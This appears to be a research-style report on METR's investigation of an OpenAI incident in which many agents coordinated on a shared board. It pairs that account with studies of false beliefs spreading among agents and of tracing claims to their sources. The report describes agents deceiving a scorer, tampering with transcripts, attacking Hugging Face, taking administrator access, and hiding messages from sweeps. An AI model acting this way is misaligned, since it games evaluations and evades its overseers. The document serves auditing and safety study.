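It was worth covering every transcript because a small sample would probably miss rare behaviours. If three to six of 1,300 agents considered alerting a human, a random sample of 30 transcripts would include none of them about nine times in ten. An investigator with only that sample could easily have concluded that no agent had considered it.

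The counts are approximate. The sweep for alerts to humans flagged ten passages, about half of which were false alarms, and the sweep for tampering missed some real cases, including one by the board's founder. The counts also depend on how tampering is defined. When the classifier used a narrow definition, at least 20% of agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, but earlier estimates with looser criteria were around 50%. An auditor could measure how much a sweep misses by adding known examples to some transcripts and counting how many it flags.

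Overlapping sweeps also helped. Some agents wrote messages into the descriptive fields of stored files, a channel that the sweep for communication outside the board missed but the sweep for deleted messages found.

### Finding the messages that changed what agents did

The investigators could trace 100 messages by exhaustive search but not tens of thousands, so for the larger set they started from the transcripts. In each context window, GPT-5.6 Sol picked out the five most important messages the agent wrote and the ten most important it read, then summarised each in light of what the agent was doing. A program matched the messages written to the messages read, using distinctive identifiers where the full text was not available.

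The resulting database makes cryptic messages much easier to understand, because it links each one to the reasoning of the agents that wrote and used it. A second model, GPT-5.6 Terra, used this context to sort messages into 56 lines of work. It often confused attempts to tamper with transcripts with attempts to trick the scorer, so the investigators merged the two categories.

The database has about 110,000 messages, although the board held only a little over 70,000 messages and files. METR believes that most of the excess is messages that agents tried and failed to post, for instance because they were too long. Failed matches, which count one message twice, probably account for only 2% to 10%. Because the database is built from the transcripts, investigators cannot use it to detect missing transcripts and still need the slower search from the board back to the transcripts.

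Because a simple count gives a greeting the same weight as a working exploit, the investigators made a second version of their charts that weighted messages by their effect. Each time an agent read a message and responded to it, the model rated how much the agent had changed what it was doing, on a scale from 1 to 5. They squared the rating and added the result to the total for that line of work in the hour when the agent read the message.

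Suppose 20 agents read a status update and each makes a tiny change, rated 1, while two agents read about a new exploit and abandon their other work to use it, rated 5. Summing the squared ratings gives the update 20 × 1² = 20 and the exploit 2 × 5² = 50. Without squaring, the update would score higher, 20 to 10. Squaring the ratings is a judgment call that can change which message looks more important, so an auditor who uses such a score should check whether the main conclusions hold without it.

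A small number of messages on the board accounted for much of the total importance. The highest-ranking message, from the afternoon of July 9, contained the first code for placing altered program images in the store. The attack was also more prominent among important messages. At around 16:00 on July 11, a majority of all messages concerned Hugging Face, compared with about 90% of those the model rated very important.

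The investigators counted a read only if the agent used what it had read, so the database leaves out agents that read a message and ignored it. Investigators can use it to identify influential messages, but not to work out what proportion of readers a message influenced. The ratings are also a model's judgment, based on what an agent wrote and did, of what the agent would have done without the message, so the agent might have taken the same step anyway.

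### What stayed missing

The search that produced the final set could find only agents that had used the main board. Agents also left messages elsewhere in the store and exchanged files through outside services, including datasets on Hugging Face. OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95% of unauthorised messages in the store during the period. METR found this plausible but did not examine it closely. Its sweeps suggested that only a small share of communication took place outside the store.

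A wider investigation would have had many more places to search. According to its technical report, on July 20 OpenAI disabled 311 repositories (separate sections of the store) that agents had used for messages. This is consistent with the 95% estimate, because the count includes the week after July 13 and many repositories may have held only a few messages.

The search is even harder if investigators do not know where to look. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for cases in which its models had gained unauthorised internet access during security tests, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. It disclosed three cases on July 30, but did not discover a fourth, from January, until August.

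Most of the early history of the board's conventions, which may go back to the notes from May, is missing. The investigators saw only one transcript from before July 6, when OpenAI replaced the store with a fresh copy. OpenAI told them that this had erased the earlier messages, but it also wrote in its own report that it had preserved the old system's storage, so some of the messages may still exist. Until someone studies them, it will be unclear which habits the July agents invented and which they had picked up earlier.

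The copy of the board may also have gaps, because OpenAI made it a day after agents had gained administrator access to the system that ran the store. The sweeps found no successful deletion, but the investigators had no transcripts from that day. METR has since argued, in an October 2026 post summarised on its updates page, that companies should protect the tools they use to observe agents as critical security infrastructure.

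Outsiders know less than the investigators did because OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators' private version quoted more than 100 passages from chains of thought, but OpenAI allowed only 30 direct quotations, so the published report paraphrases others. OpenAI also withheld the method for estimating how long resets lasted, without which outsiders cannot repeat the calculation. METR states that, apart from omissions noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions.

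Some readers were not satisfied, and one argued in the discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong that a report over which OpenAI had such control could not be called independent. METR acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators affected some of its decisions about the text. The redactions it marks mostly concern the agents' budgets, the resets and how OpenAI trained the research model. They make the report harder to check but do not alter the tracing results.

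### Experiments that the investigators could not run

Another reader in the same discussion objected that the investigators had no access to the model behind 95% of the activity and apparently could not run ablation experiments, in which researchers remove one possible cause to see whether the behaviour changes. Someone replied that OpenAI had at least widened the investigators' access twice when the first data was not enough.

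Wider access raised coverage from about a quarter of the attack messages to nearly all messages on the main board. This greatly improved the evidence about what happened, but added little about what would have happened under other conditions. For example, the investigators had only the order of events and the agents' stated reasons to judge whether agents would have joined the attack if the board had shown nobody else doing so, or whether personal mailboxes would have spread without public instructions.

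METR had described fuller investigations just before its first visit. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR proposed searching a model's training data for similar incidents and thought it would help to remove parts of that data and study the effect. OpenAI's agreement with the investigators excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

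Follow-up tests could also change how people interpret the behaviour. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that a harmful action alone does not prove that a model has harmful aims, and that closer study of alarming cases has mostly found benign explanations. In the OpenAI case, many agents wrote in their chains of thought that the attack was out of scope, which rules out the simplest benign explanation, that they thought it was part of their task. The chains of thought are weaker evidence of why the agents went ahead anyway.

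The investigators could query GPT-5.6 Sol, but only about 5% of the agents ran on it, and the research model might have reacted differently. OpenAI had stopped all use of the research model on July 25, four days before the first visit. It moved the saved versions to restricted storage, so the experiments could still be run if the company allows them.

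## How false premises spread among agents that cite one another

Most of the joint work on the OpenAI board rested on the false premise that the scorer would check how agents had obtained their flags. The agents had good reasons to expect this. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), the paper that introduced the hacking test, counts an attempt as successful only if the agent submits the right flag and a second AI agent, the judge, reads the full transcript and concludes that the first one used the intended bug. According to METR, the agents were also told in their instructions that any other approach would fail. But the agents wrongly assumed that OpenAI ran the test as the paper describes it. METR understands that OpenAI never used the judge.

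### How the belief reached the group

The belief mattered because the agents could already work out their flags. Within an hour of the board's first message, agent c03220 posted that the flags probably came from a standard formula, with a default key and some details of the task as inputs. Another agent, V8SAME, later extracted the real flag from its target program and found that it matched the computed one. METR believes agents could have achieved a perfect score by submitting the computed flags, but they instead set out to deceive a judge that did not exist.

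The founder passed the belief to its successor in a reply that included these words:

`CURRENT_HMAC_CANDIDATE_KNOWN_BUT_UNWRITTEN_SCORER_STRICT_CAUSAL`

HMAC is the formula for computing flags. The founder knew the probable flag but could not use it because the scorer was "causal," the agents' term for a scorer that checks how an agent got its flag.

The two claims look equally reliable in this message, but the evidence for them was very different. An agent could check the formula against a real flag, as V8SAME did. The claim about the scorer came from a paper on how other people had run the test, and the founder neither cited a source for it nor expressed any doubt.

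Most of the successor's assignments were about making an illegitimate flag look legitimate, by replacing the target programs or by tampering with the transcripts or the grading. For each link, the table separates what the records document from what a reader has to infer.

| Link | Documented | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Paper to belief | The paper describes a judge that reads transcripts, and agents who had read it expected one | How many agents read the paper and how many relied on others |
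| Belief to label | The founder called the scorer "STRICT_CAUSAL" | Who coined the label |
| Founder to successor | The founder sent the reply, and the successor planned around the check | That the reply is what convinced the successor |
| Successor to group | Most of the successor's assignments were about deceiving the scorer | How many recipients already believed in the check |
| Belief to attack | Almost all the agents in the sample of 100 attackers wanted access to the scorer or information about it | That they would have stayed out of the attack without the belief |

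The successor may not have got its belief from the founder. It had the same task and could have read the same paper, so it might have reached the same conclusion alone. METR also notes that many agents were already working on these projects when the successor began to coordinate them. The successor may therefore have organised agents around a belief that most of them already held, rather than spreading it to them.

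### Why the reset theories did not last

Agents gave up some of their other false beliefs within hours. When their sandboxes began to reset without warning, agent 60432A suggested that they were probably running out of memory. Many other agents then reported resets that happened when they were using hardly any memory, and the theory fell out of favour.

OUR057A's forecast that resets would come at regular intervals was just as short-lived. OUR057A had seen only a few resets, but it wrote "PROVES" where 60432A had written "LIKELY". It predicted the next wave for 20:20, less than an hour and a half away, so others soon saw that the forecast was wrong.

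ARC23991NEW made the later, equally wrong forecast that led other agents to rush their experiments. It had seen two large waves of resets around midnight on July 10 and assumed that more would follow at similar intervals. It warned other agents, including URI23816B.

One possible explanation is that agents corrected the beliefs they could test without giving up much, though this is an inference and not a finding of METR. Any agent that had gone through a reset could test the memory theory by recalling what it had been running. Testing a forecast only required waiting, although the agents that ARC23991NEW had warned acted before the time was up. An agent could test the belief about the scorer only by submitting its computed flag, which ended its run.

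The risk of losing a run cannot be the whole explanation, because one test that ended an agent's run did change what the other agents on the board believed. Early on July 9, an agent called 53927 volunteered to force a reset by a risky method. It never reported back, and its transcript ends right after the experiment. Over the next ten minutes, others grew increasingly worried and eventually told everyone not to repeat the test. They could infer the result from 53927's silence, but they could not learn a submission's result this way, because every agent stopped after submitting, whether it had passed or failed. METR did not look closely at what agents finally submitted, so some may have passed with computed flags without the others ever finding out.

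Whether other agents could see the result therefore seems to have mattered at least as much as the effort the test took. This remains a hypothesis, because there were so few cases and the beliefs also differed in other ways. A published paper and the agents' own instructions supported the belief about the scorer.

### What a claim loses in a handoff

Controlled experiments can measure how much a message changes as it passes between agents. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this by having three agents turn a technical report on a product into an advertisement. The first agent interpreted the report, the second drafted an advertisement from that interpretation, and the third polished the draft. Only the first agent saw the original report.

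GPT-5 then compared each advertisement with the report and rated the drift in meaning from 1 (fully accurate) to 10 (fabricated). A rating of 4 to 6 meant that the advertisement left out important limits, such as a device being waterproof only in a pool, and 7 or 8 meant severe inaccuracies. The average ratings for the five products, with three runs each, ranged from 5.67 to 7.33.

They also sorted 61 changes by type:

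| Type of change | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 32 | 52% |
| Exaggeration | 24 | 39% |
| Misrepresentation | 3 | 5% |
| Fabrication | 2 | 3% |

The high share of omissions fits the deleted-folder example, in which the notes agent made a claim misleading just by shortening it. An auditor who checks each message only for false statements would miss many such changes. The ratings are weaker evidence of how much drift to expect in other work, because advertising encourages exaggeration. The researchers also did not have a single agent write the advertisement from the full report for comparison, so the experiment does not show how much of the drift came from the handoffs.

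The claim about "STRICT_CAUSAL" may have lost its caveats in the same way. A careful agent would have written that the paper describes a judge and that OpenAI might be using one. But METR quotes no such message, and the agents may have been certain from the start.

### Planted claims and repetition

Researchers can measure the spread of a false claim more directly by planting it themselves. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) invented 540 claims for *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, each assigning a made-up thing to a category. They tested the claims on groups of six agents, in which one agent, the fabricator, had instructions to promote the claim and the other five had to judge it.

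In each of ten rounds, the agents searched a simulated web and read messages from their neighbours. They then accepted the claim, rejected it or declared themselves uncertain, and updated their private memories. The fabricator published a supporting article every round, and so did any other agent that accepted the claim. Those articles could then turn up in everyone's searches.

As a baseline, the researchers put each claim to each model once, without messages, articles or memories. The table shows six of the ten models. The group figures are averages over three patterns of who could message whom.

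| Model | Accepted when asked alone | Accepted after ten rounds | Claims that all five agents accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.2% | 35.1% | 31.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.6% | 39.9% | 37.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.6% | 50.4% | 43.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.0% | 68.7% | 65.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.2% | 88.1% | 85.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 94.5% | 92.5% |

A model that rejects a claim when asked alone may therefore accept it in a group. However, besides the presence of other agents, the groups also had articles in favour of the claim and none against it, since the original web pages did not mention the invented things. An agent that reads about an unknown product in several articles has some reason to believe that it exists. This justification is weaker for the claims that the researchers had classed as impossible, which Qwen agents still accepted 82% of the time.

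Yu and colleagues also silenced the fabricator after five rounds, leaving its articles and the other agents' memories in place. Five rounds later, acceptance had changed by less than one percentage point at every level of plausibility, in both models they tested. By then the claim no longer depended on the fabricator. The planted scripture in TerraLingua similarly spread mainly through agents that had never read the original. Removing the agent that started a false claim may therefore come too late to stop it.

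The role of repetition in the experiment is less clear. Agents that accepted a claim published articles that others could take for further evidence and so reinforce the belief. But acceptance stayed high when the researchers stopped these agents from publishing. A single persistent fabricator persuaded most groups, and increasing the number to five raised acceptance only from 84.4% to 88.5%.

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) followed a single error through groups of agents built with six popular software frameworks. They put a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source into the first agent's instructions. In five of the six frameworks, every agent repeated the notice or relied on it, even though some of the groups had agents assigned to review the others' work. The first agent had little reason to doubt its own instructions, so the later agents' failure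 to catch the error is more telling.

The researchers described the spread with an equation:

sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ) sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − Πⱼ (1 − β sⱼ(t))]

Here sᵢ(t) is the probability that agent i has adopted the error by round t, and δ is the chance that an agent drops the error in a given round. β is the chance that a message from an agent that has adopted the error persuades a reader. The product Π runs over the agents whose messages agent i reads.

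For groups in which agents broadcast their messages to one another, the best fit was β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025. An agent that reads a message from one adopter then has a 37% chance of adopting the error in that round. With three adopters, the chance is 1 − 0.63³, or 75%, and with five it is 90%. In this model, each repetition counts as a new attempt to persuade, even if they all trace back to the same notice.

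A group would behave this way if agents mistook repetition for independent confirmation, but the fit does not prove that they did. Agents might instead be more likely to notice a claim that appears several times. The researchers also tried a slightly different equation, which fitted these groups almost as well.

Measurements can exaggerate how far an error spreads. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes groups in which some agents received wrong details about a trip or a software project. When an agent pointed out a teammate's error, the automated judge counted the error as that agent's own, so a group correcting a mistake could appear to be spreading it. Xie and colleagues avoided this by excluding mentions that rejected the error. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) also plants small errors, but its judge scores the group's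 final answer and counts a refusal as wrong. A group that noticed the error and declined to answer would therefore score no better than one that believed it.

### Deference to a named source

The source of a claim can influence agents more than the evidence for it. Huang and colleagues tested this with five agents that handled a medical case in turn. One proposed the treatment that matched clinical guidelines. The next, playing a senior clinician with strong biases, recommended a worse one. An auditor then checked the case for procedural errors, and a final agent issued the plan.

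The group chose the right treatment in all ten runs when the last two agents had no special information about the clinician. When their prompts described the clinician as highly experienced, the group chose the wrong treatment in all ten runs, although the prompts also included a warning that authorities can be mistaken. The case evidence was the same in both conditions.

The contrast is too sharp to be chance, and it shows that a description of a colleague can reverse a group's decision. But all the runs used the same roles and nearly the same prompts, so they don't show how often this happens in other groups. The auditor's role also made deference more likely, because its instructions limited it to checks such as allergies and doses. Xie and colleagues likewise found that false claims spread much further when they appeared to come from an authority.

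Agents on the OpenAI board also relied on names and roles, such as when the successor took the founder's word about some source code. In a riskier case, METR found an agent that considered whether to verify a message's cryptographic signature, noted that the message looked as if it came from an agent called FreshX, and apparently went ahead without checking. It then told the board that it had acted on signed authorisation. A later reader would probably assume that somebody had verified the signature.

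### Errors that copies of one model share

Nearly all the agents on the OpenAI board ran on the same research model. Copies of a model tend to interpret a text in the same way, so many agents could have read the ExploitGym paper and separately assumed that OpenAI used the judge. An agent that asked its peers would then have found widespread agreement, but this would have been weak evidence even if no agent had copied another, because the same habits of reasoning would have produced every answer.

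This is an inference, but investigators with the transcripts could test it by looking for agents that wrote about the judge before seeing the board. They could also check whether the few agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol were more doubtful, though that model comes from the same company and may have similar habits.

Agents in a group can be much more likely to accept the same claims than they would be if they decided independently. When Yu and colleagues planted claims among five GPT-5.5 agents, the agents accepted 50.4% of them on average. If each had decided independently with that probability, all five would have accepted the same claim about 3% of the time (0.504⁵), but they did so 43.1% of the time. Their shared model could explain part of the difference, but so could their influence on one another, or the fact that some claims are easier to believe than others.

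False claims can spread between agents that run on different models. In another test, a fabricator running on the small Qwen3-8B also persuaded agents running on other models. In these experiments, agents rarely accepted the claims on their own before the group met, so most of the error came from what they read in the group. On the OpenAI board, however, each agent could have made the mistake before reading any messages.

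### When discussion corrects an error

The same pressure to agree can correct a mistake or cause one. In another experiment, Huang and colleagues had ten agents debate how to fix a phone that overheated. Analysts, who relied on user reviews, wanted to slow down the processor. Engineers, who had diagnostic logs that pointed to a software fault, correctly proposed a patch. A moderator heard both sides over five rounds and made the decision.

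| Majority | Moderator's initial preference | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Seven engineers | Slower processor (wrong) | Switched to the patch in 3 of 4 runs |
| Seven analysts | Patch (right) | Switched to the slower processor in 4 of 4 runs |

The moderator usually followed the majority, so the discussion helped only when most participants had the better evidence. Four runs per condition are too few to tell whether a correct majority is more or less persuasive than a wrong one.

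A similar experiment asked ten agents to judge a false news story. Seven searched popular sources, three checked specialist ones, and a summary agent gave the verdict, wrongly calling the story true in six of ten runs. *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and Wang, 2025), a web summary of the research, overstates this result by saying that the group overruled the experts "every single time". The web summary lists GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash as the models tested, so newer models may behave differently.

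A group's structure can also limit how far an error spreads. Xie and colleagues compared two frameworks in which a coordinator exchanges messages with several workers. An error that began with the coordinator reached every agent, but one that began with a worker reached only 10% to 16% of them. The coordinator has to accept a worker's error before it can spread, so this structure protects the group only as long as the coordinator is right.

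Correcting a false claim after it has spread seems to require evidence about that particular claim. Yu and colleagues tried four measures in groups where 84.4% of agents would otherwise have accepted the planted claims:

| Measure | Agents that still accepted the claim |
|---|---|
| Labelling the original web pages as official | 83.4% |
| Reminding agents to think independently and weigh evidence | 79.7% |
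| Adding articles that refute the claim | 57.1% |
| Sending a correction to every agent | 27.8% |

The general measures achieved little even though they applied from the start. The specific measures worked much better, although they began only after the fabricator had gone silent. A refuting article helps only if an agent finds it and trusts it over the articles that support the claim, whereas every agent sees a correction sent to all of them. Even so, more than a quarter of agents still accepted a claim after being told it was false.

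Mistakes may become harder to correct over time because agents build later work on them, but the evidence for this is thin. Xie and colleagues report that erroneous work increased from 1.0 to 3.9 rounds when they intervened at step 6 instead of step 2. This measure counts the erroneous work that accumulated before they intervened, so it would increase even if late corrections worked as well as early ones.

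None of the agents on the OpenAI board knew how OpenAI graded the test, so no one there could correct the others about the scorer, and a longer discussion would not have helped without new evidence. The successor looked for evidence through volunteers such as URI23816B, whose program revealed little about the scorer. Another agent, EARLY[big], later agreed to end its run for a more ambitious attempt, despite having a very large budget left. METR discovered this late in its investigation and could not determine what came of it.

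## Methods for tracing a premise to its source

An auditor traces a premise by working backwards, one statement at a time, from the action that depended on it to what the earliest agent in the chain had seen. METR's message tracing on the OpenAI board covered the part of this that involves finding which agent wrote a given message. The auditor also has to find out where that agent got the claim.

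### Provenance graphs

A provenance graph is a diagram whose nodes are claims, pieces of evidence, agents and actions, each linked to what it came from. The usual vocabulary comes from the World Wide Web Consortium's standard *PROV-DM* (2013), which has three kinds of node. An entity is a thing, such as a file. An activity happens over a period of time. An agent, as Dublin Core summarizes it, is responsible for an activity or for an entity's existence. In an audit, claims and pieces of evidence are entities, and reading, writing and deleting are activities.

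The auditor mainly needs three links: "derived from", "read by" and "acted on". PROV has a relation for derivation, but its "used" relation covers both reading and acting. An auditor should distinguish the two, because an agent can read a file and ignore its contents. The table applies the links to the deleted-folder example.

| Item | Link | Linked to | What would establish the link |
|---|---|---|---|
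| Survey agent's note | derived from | 30 days of access logs | The survey agent's transcript contains the logs |
| Shortened note | derived from | Survey agent's note | The notes agent opened the entry and rewrote it |
| Line in the deletion list | derived from | Shortened note | The line refers to the notes |
| Deletion list and shortened note | read by | Deletion agent | Its transcript contains the text of both |
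| Deletion of the folder | acted on | Deletion list and shortened note | The agent's reasoning mentions both entries |

In the graph, both routes back from the deletion end at the same 30 days of logs.

Some systems record part of such a graph automatically. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the W3C standard to AI agents. Its software saves each tool's inputs and outputs, along with every prompt and the model's response and settings. The paper's example is a metal 3D-printing project at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, in which a language model chooses how to print each layer based partly on its earlier choices. If a layer comes out badly, an engineer could follow the graph back through those choices to the sensor data. *LLM Agents for Interactive Workflow Provenance* (2025) describes a similar design that streams the records to a database and adds an AI agent for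 querying them.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a program placed between agents and their models to save every request and reply without changing the agents.

But even a complete record of prompts links a response only to the whole prompt. As with the read log in Li and colleagues' test system, the auditor still has to work out which notes in the prompt the agent relied on.

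### The tracing procedure

An auditor who starts from a claim in a shared store can proceed as follows:

1. **Extract the claim.** Write it as one sentence that could be true or false, with any limits its author stated. Split a message that makes several claims.
2. **Find earlier equivalents.** Search the shared store and the transcripts for the same claim, including in other words.
3. **Confirm the reading.** Check that the earlier statement was in the later agent's context before that agent first made the claim.
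4. **Look for reliance.** Check whether the agent mentions the earlier statement in its reasoning or repeats an unusual detail from it, and what other sources it had.
5. **Repeat from the earlier statement.** Stop at an observation, such as a command's output or a document from outside the group, or at an agent that had nothing to support the claim.

If the trace ends at an observation, the auditor still has to check whether that observation supports the claim. If it ends without a source, the agent may have made the claim up, or the record of its evidence may be missing. The auditor can tell which only if the agent's transcript is complete up to the point where the trace ends.

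The claim about how to compute flags on the OpenAI board is a good example because the agents tested it. The agent c03220 put it forward in this message:

`zzINFO_DEFAULT_FLAG_SEED_HMAC_PUBLIC_PAPER_CONFIRMED`

The "seed" is the key used in the formula, and the paper is apparently the one on ExploitGym. An auditor would check whether c03220 had opened the paper and how the paper describes the formula. But a paper about the test cannot establish that OpenAI kept the default key, so "CONFIRMED" was stronger than this source justified. The missing evidence came later, when V8SAME compared a computed flag with a real one. Agents that relied on the formula before that comparison had only a paper and an assumption to support it, so the auditor needs to know when each agent adopted the claim.

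### Why counting reports misleads

Suppose an auditor gives a claim odds of 1 to 4, or a 20% chance of being true, before reading any reports. Each report has a likelihood ratio of 3, which means that an agent is three times as likely to make it if the claim is true as if it is false. Each independent report then multiplies the odds by 3:

odds after n independent reports = 1/4 × 3ⁿ

Odds of a to b correspond to a probability of a/(a + b).

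| Independent reports | Odds | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 1 | 3 to 4 | 43% |
| 2 | 9 to 4 | 69% |
| 3 | 27 to 4 | 87% |
| 5 | 243 to 4 | 98% |

If one agent made the report and four others copied it, the probability stays at 43%. The four would have repeated the report whether or not it was true, so their copies have a likelihood ratio of 1. A reader who treated the five reports as independent would be almost certain of the claim, even though it is more likely false than true.

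Agents that check a claim before repeating it add evidence. If each of the four makes its own rough check, and is 1.5 times as likely to pass on a true claim as a false one, the odds that the claim is true become 3/4 × 1.5⁴, or about 3.8 to 1, which is a probability of 79%. To weigh a repeated claim, the auditor therefore has to find out what each agent did before repeating it.

Scientists can create false confidence in the same way. The neurologist Steven Greenberg documented a case in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (BMJ, 2009). He studied the claim that β amyloid, a protein best known from Alzheimer's disease, injures the muscles of patients with inclusion body myositis. He found 242 papers and 675 citations that addressed the claim, with 220,553 citation paths supporting it.

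There are more than 300 paths for every citation because paths share links. If a review cites two papers that both cite the same experiment, two paths lead from the review to that single experiment.

Greenberg found that authors neglected papers that weakened or refuted the claim, and that papers with no data on it made it seem much better supported. Some authors also cited a hypothesis as fact without new evidence, much as the planning agent changed "unused" to "confirmed unused". Greenberg could work from reference lists, but agents rarely provide them, so an auditor usually has to reconstruct the citations before analysing them.

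### Where a trace can go wrong

When agents paraphrase and shorten a premise, they can remove every word that an auditor would search for. Suppose an agent writes, "Exports failed twice after 18:00, perhaps because the backup was running." A second agent shortens this to "no exports after 18:00", and a third calls it "the evening freeze". A search for "evening freeze" will not find the original note. The auditor is more likely to find it by tracing each wording to the one before it. Searching by meaning also helps, but less with labels such as "STRICT_CAUSAL", which mean little outside the group.

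Similar wording can also suggest a link that does not exist. An agent on the smaller board that preceded the main one posted this message:

`FLAC38347-PUBLIC-HMAC-SEED-PAPER-CONFIRMED-SEE-ALL`

The message on the smaller board shares five words with c03220's message. One agent may have copied the other, or both may have read the same paper and summarised it in the same way. METR does not know when the message on the smaller board appeared, so the direction of any copying is also uncertain. An auditor would need the agents' transcripts to find out what happened, as with the two inventors of personal mailboxes.

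Copies of one model can make the same mistake without communicating. Suppose five of them read an invoice with the due date 04/07/2026 and all report April 7, although the supplier writes the day first and means July 4. The graph correctly shows that each agent read the invoice itself. But if copies of this model always read such dates alike, the other four reports add no evidence to the first, and the probability in the earlier calculation again stays at 43%. To get independent evidence, the auditor could show the invoice to a different model or ask the supplier.

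Some reads do not appear in the log. For example, a harness may insert the shared notes into every agent's context at the start of a run, without a tool call. If the log contains only the agents' outputs, an agent that repeats one of those notes appears to have made it up. Chen and colleagues tested the effect of missing records by having a model look for the step that caused a failure. The model found the step in 30% of cases with full records, but in only 19% when the researchers removed the agents' inputs.

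A logged read can also be misleading, because the agent may have seen only part of what it requested. For example, a command requesting the 14-megabyte list of messages on the OpenAI board does not alone prove that the agent read a particular message.

Agents can also cite one another in a circle. Suppose agent A asks, "Is the export broken?" Agent B records this as "A reports that the export is broken." Later, A reads the entry and writes, "B confirms that the export is broken." In a graph with one node per agent, A and B support each other and the trace never ends. If each statement instead has its own node, marked with the time it appeared, the trace ends at A's question, which gives no evidence that the export is broken.

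The same name may refer to different agents. On the OpenAI board, an agent called CURRENT reproduced the method for reading Hugging Face's files on July 11, and one called CURRENT4a239 posted a public key two days later. The names do not show whether they were the same agent. If an auditor treats two agents as one, the graph may show an agent repeating itself where it relied on another agent's word.

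### What the agents' signatures could prove

The agents themselves found that the name on a message did not reliably identify its sender. At around 07:00 on July 13, one agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and set off an unwanted response. Another agent noted in its reasoning that anyone could post under any name. In response, the agents signed messages cryptographically.

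An agent creates two linked keys, keeps one private and publishes the other. It uses the private key to compute a signature for a message. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message, and changing even one character of the message makes the check fail.

An agent called CDA23 posted the first public key at 07:33 and announced that future GO orders would need a signature. METR believes CDA23 introduced the scheme largely so that agents could prove their identity when giving orders such as HOLD, GO or VETO. Some agents verified signatures, and around 08:00 one announced that it had done so before approving a plan. Another created keys it intended to use only for high-stakes messages.

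By 09:51, 19 agents had posted public keys, and by the end of the day they had signed 429 messages. CDA23 signed 90 of these, and three agents signed one each. Signed messages made up less than 1% of the board's ordinary messages that week, but most of the ordinary messages came before the scheme began.

The scheme could not establish who was entitled to a name. If an impostor had posted a key under another agent's name before the real agent did, others would have accepted the impostor's signatures. Someone who copied a private key could also sign as its owner.

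Signatures are useless to readers who do not check them, and the agent that acted on a message from FreshX apparently did not. METR found ten valid signatures from FreshX's key, so the message may well have been genuine. An auditor can check a signature long after the event, but needs the transcript to find out whether the agent checked it at the time.

In a provenance graph, a valid signature is evidence that the holder of a particular key signed a message, but not that the message is true or that its author had good grounds for it. OUR057A wrongly claimed to have proved that resets were periodic, and a signature would not have made that claim correct. To help trace a premise, a signed message would also have to identify the earlier messages or observations it relied on.

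### How well models find the step that caused a failure

Tracing a premise by hand is slow, so it would help if models could do it. The closest problem researchers have studied in depth is automatic failure attribution, in which a model reads the log of a failed run and identifies the agent and step responsible.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, created the best-known test, Who&When, with 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. The correct answer is the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. In symbols, let τ be the original run and τ⁽ⁱ,ᵗ⁾ the run after someone corrects agent i's action at step t. Let Z be 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one. The answer is the pair (i, t) with the smallest t for which:

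Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ⁱ,ᵗ⁾) = 0

Three experts decided on the reference answers by studying the logs, which took about 84 hours in total. Each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers, so the reference answers are partly a matter of judgment.

In the first tests, by Zhang and colleagues, the best results were 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step. Scores have since risen considerably. *FALAT* (June 2026) searches a log by following the dependencies between its steps. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) tested newer models by prompting them directly. The short logs in the table average 9 steps and come from automatically assembled teams of agents. The long ones average 29 steps and come from a hand-built system with five agents.

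| Source | Model or method | Logs | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *FALAT* | Best configuration | Short | 68.0% | 46.0% |
| Zheng and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Terra | Short | 65.1% | 52.4% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Opus 5 | Short | 66.7% | 50.8% |
| *FALAT* | Best configuration | Long | 73.0% | 29.1% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Opus 4.8 | Long | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Opus 5 | Long | 82.1% | 35.7% |

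The best score in the table for naming the step on long logs is 39.3%, compared with 8.8% in those first tests. Small differences between models mean little, because the percentages in the October study are consistent with test sets of only 63 short and 28 long logs. If those are the sizes, Opus 4.8 named the step correctly on just one more long log than Opus 5.

Naming the agent is easier than naming the step, partly because there are fewer options. A random guess among five agents is right 20% of the time, compared with about 3% among 29 steps. But an auditor who knows only the agent may still have to read most of its transcript to find the mistake.

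Giving a model less to read can help if the relevant parts are kept. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) filters out irrelevant details before a model makes its judgment, and its best combination of methods identified the right agent in 72.3% of cases and the right step in 50.0%. Specialised training also helps. In *CoEvo-RSI*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model together with its harness, and it beat the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro by 14 percentage points at identifying the right agent on Chen and colleagues' test.

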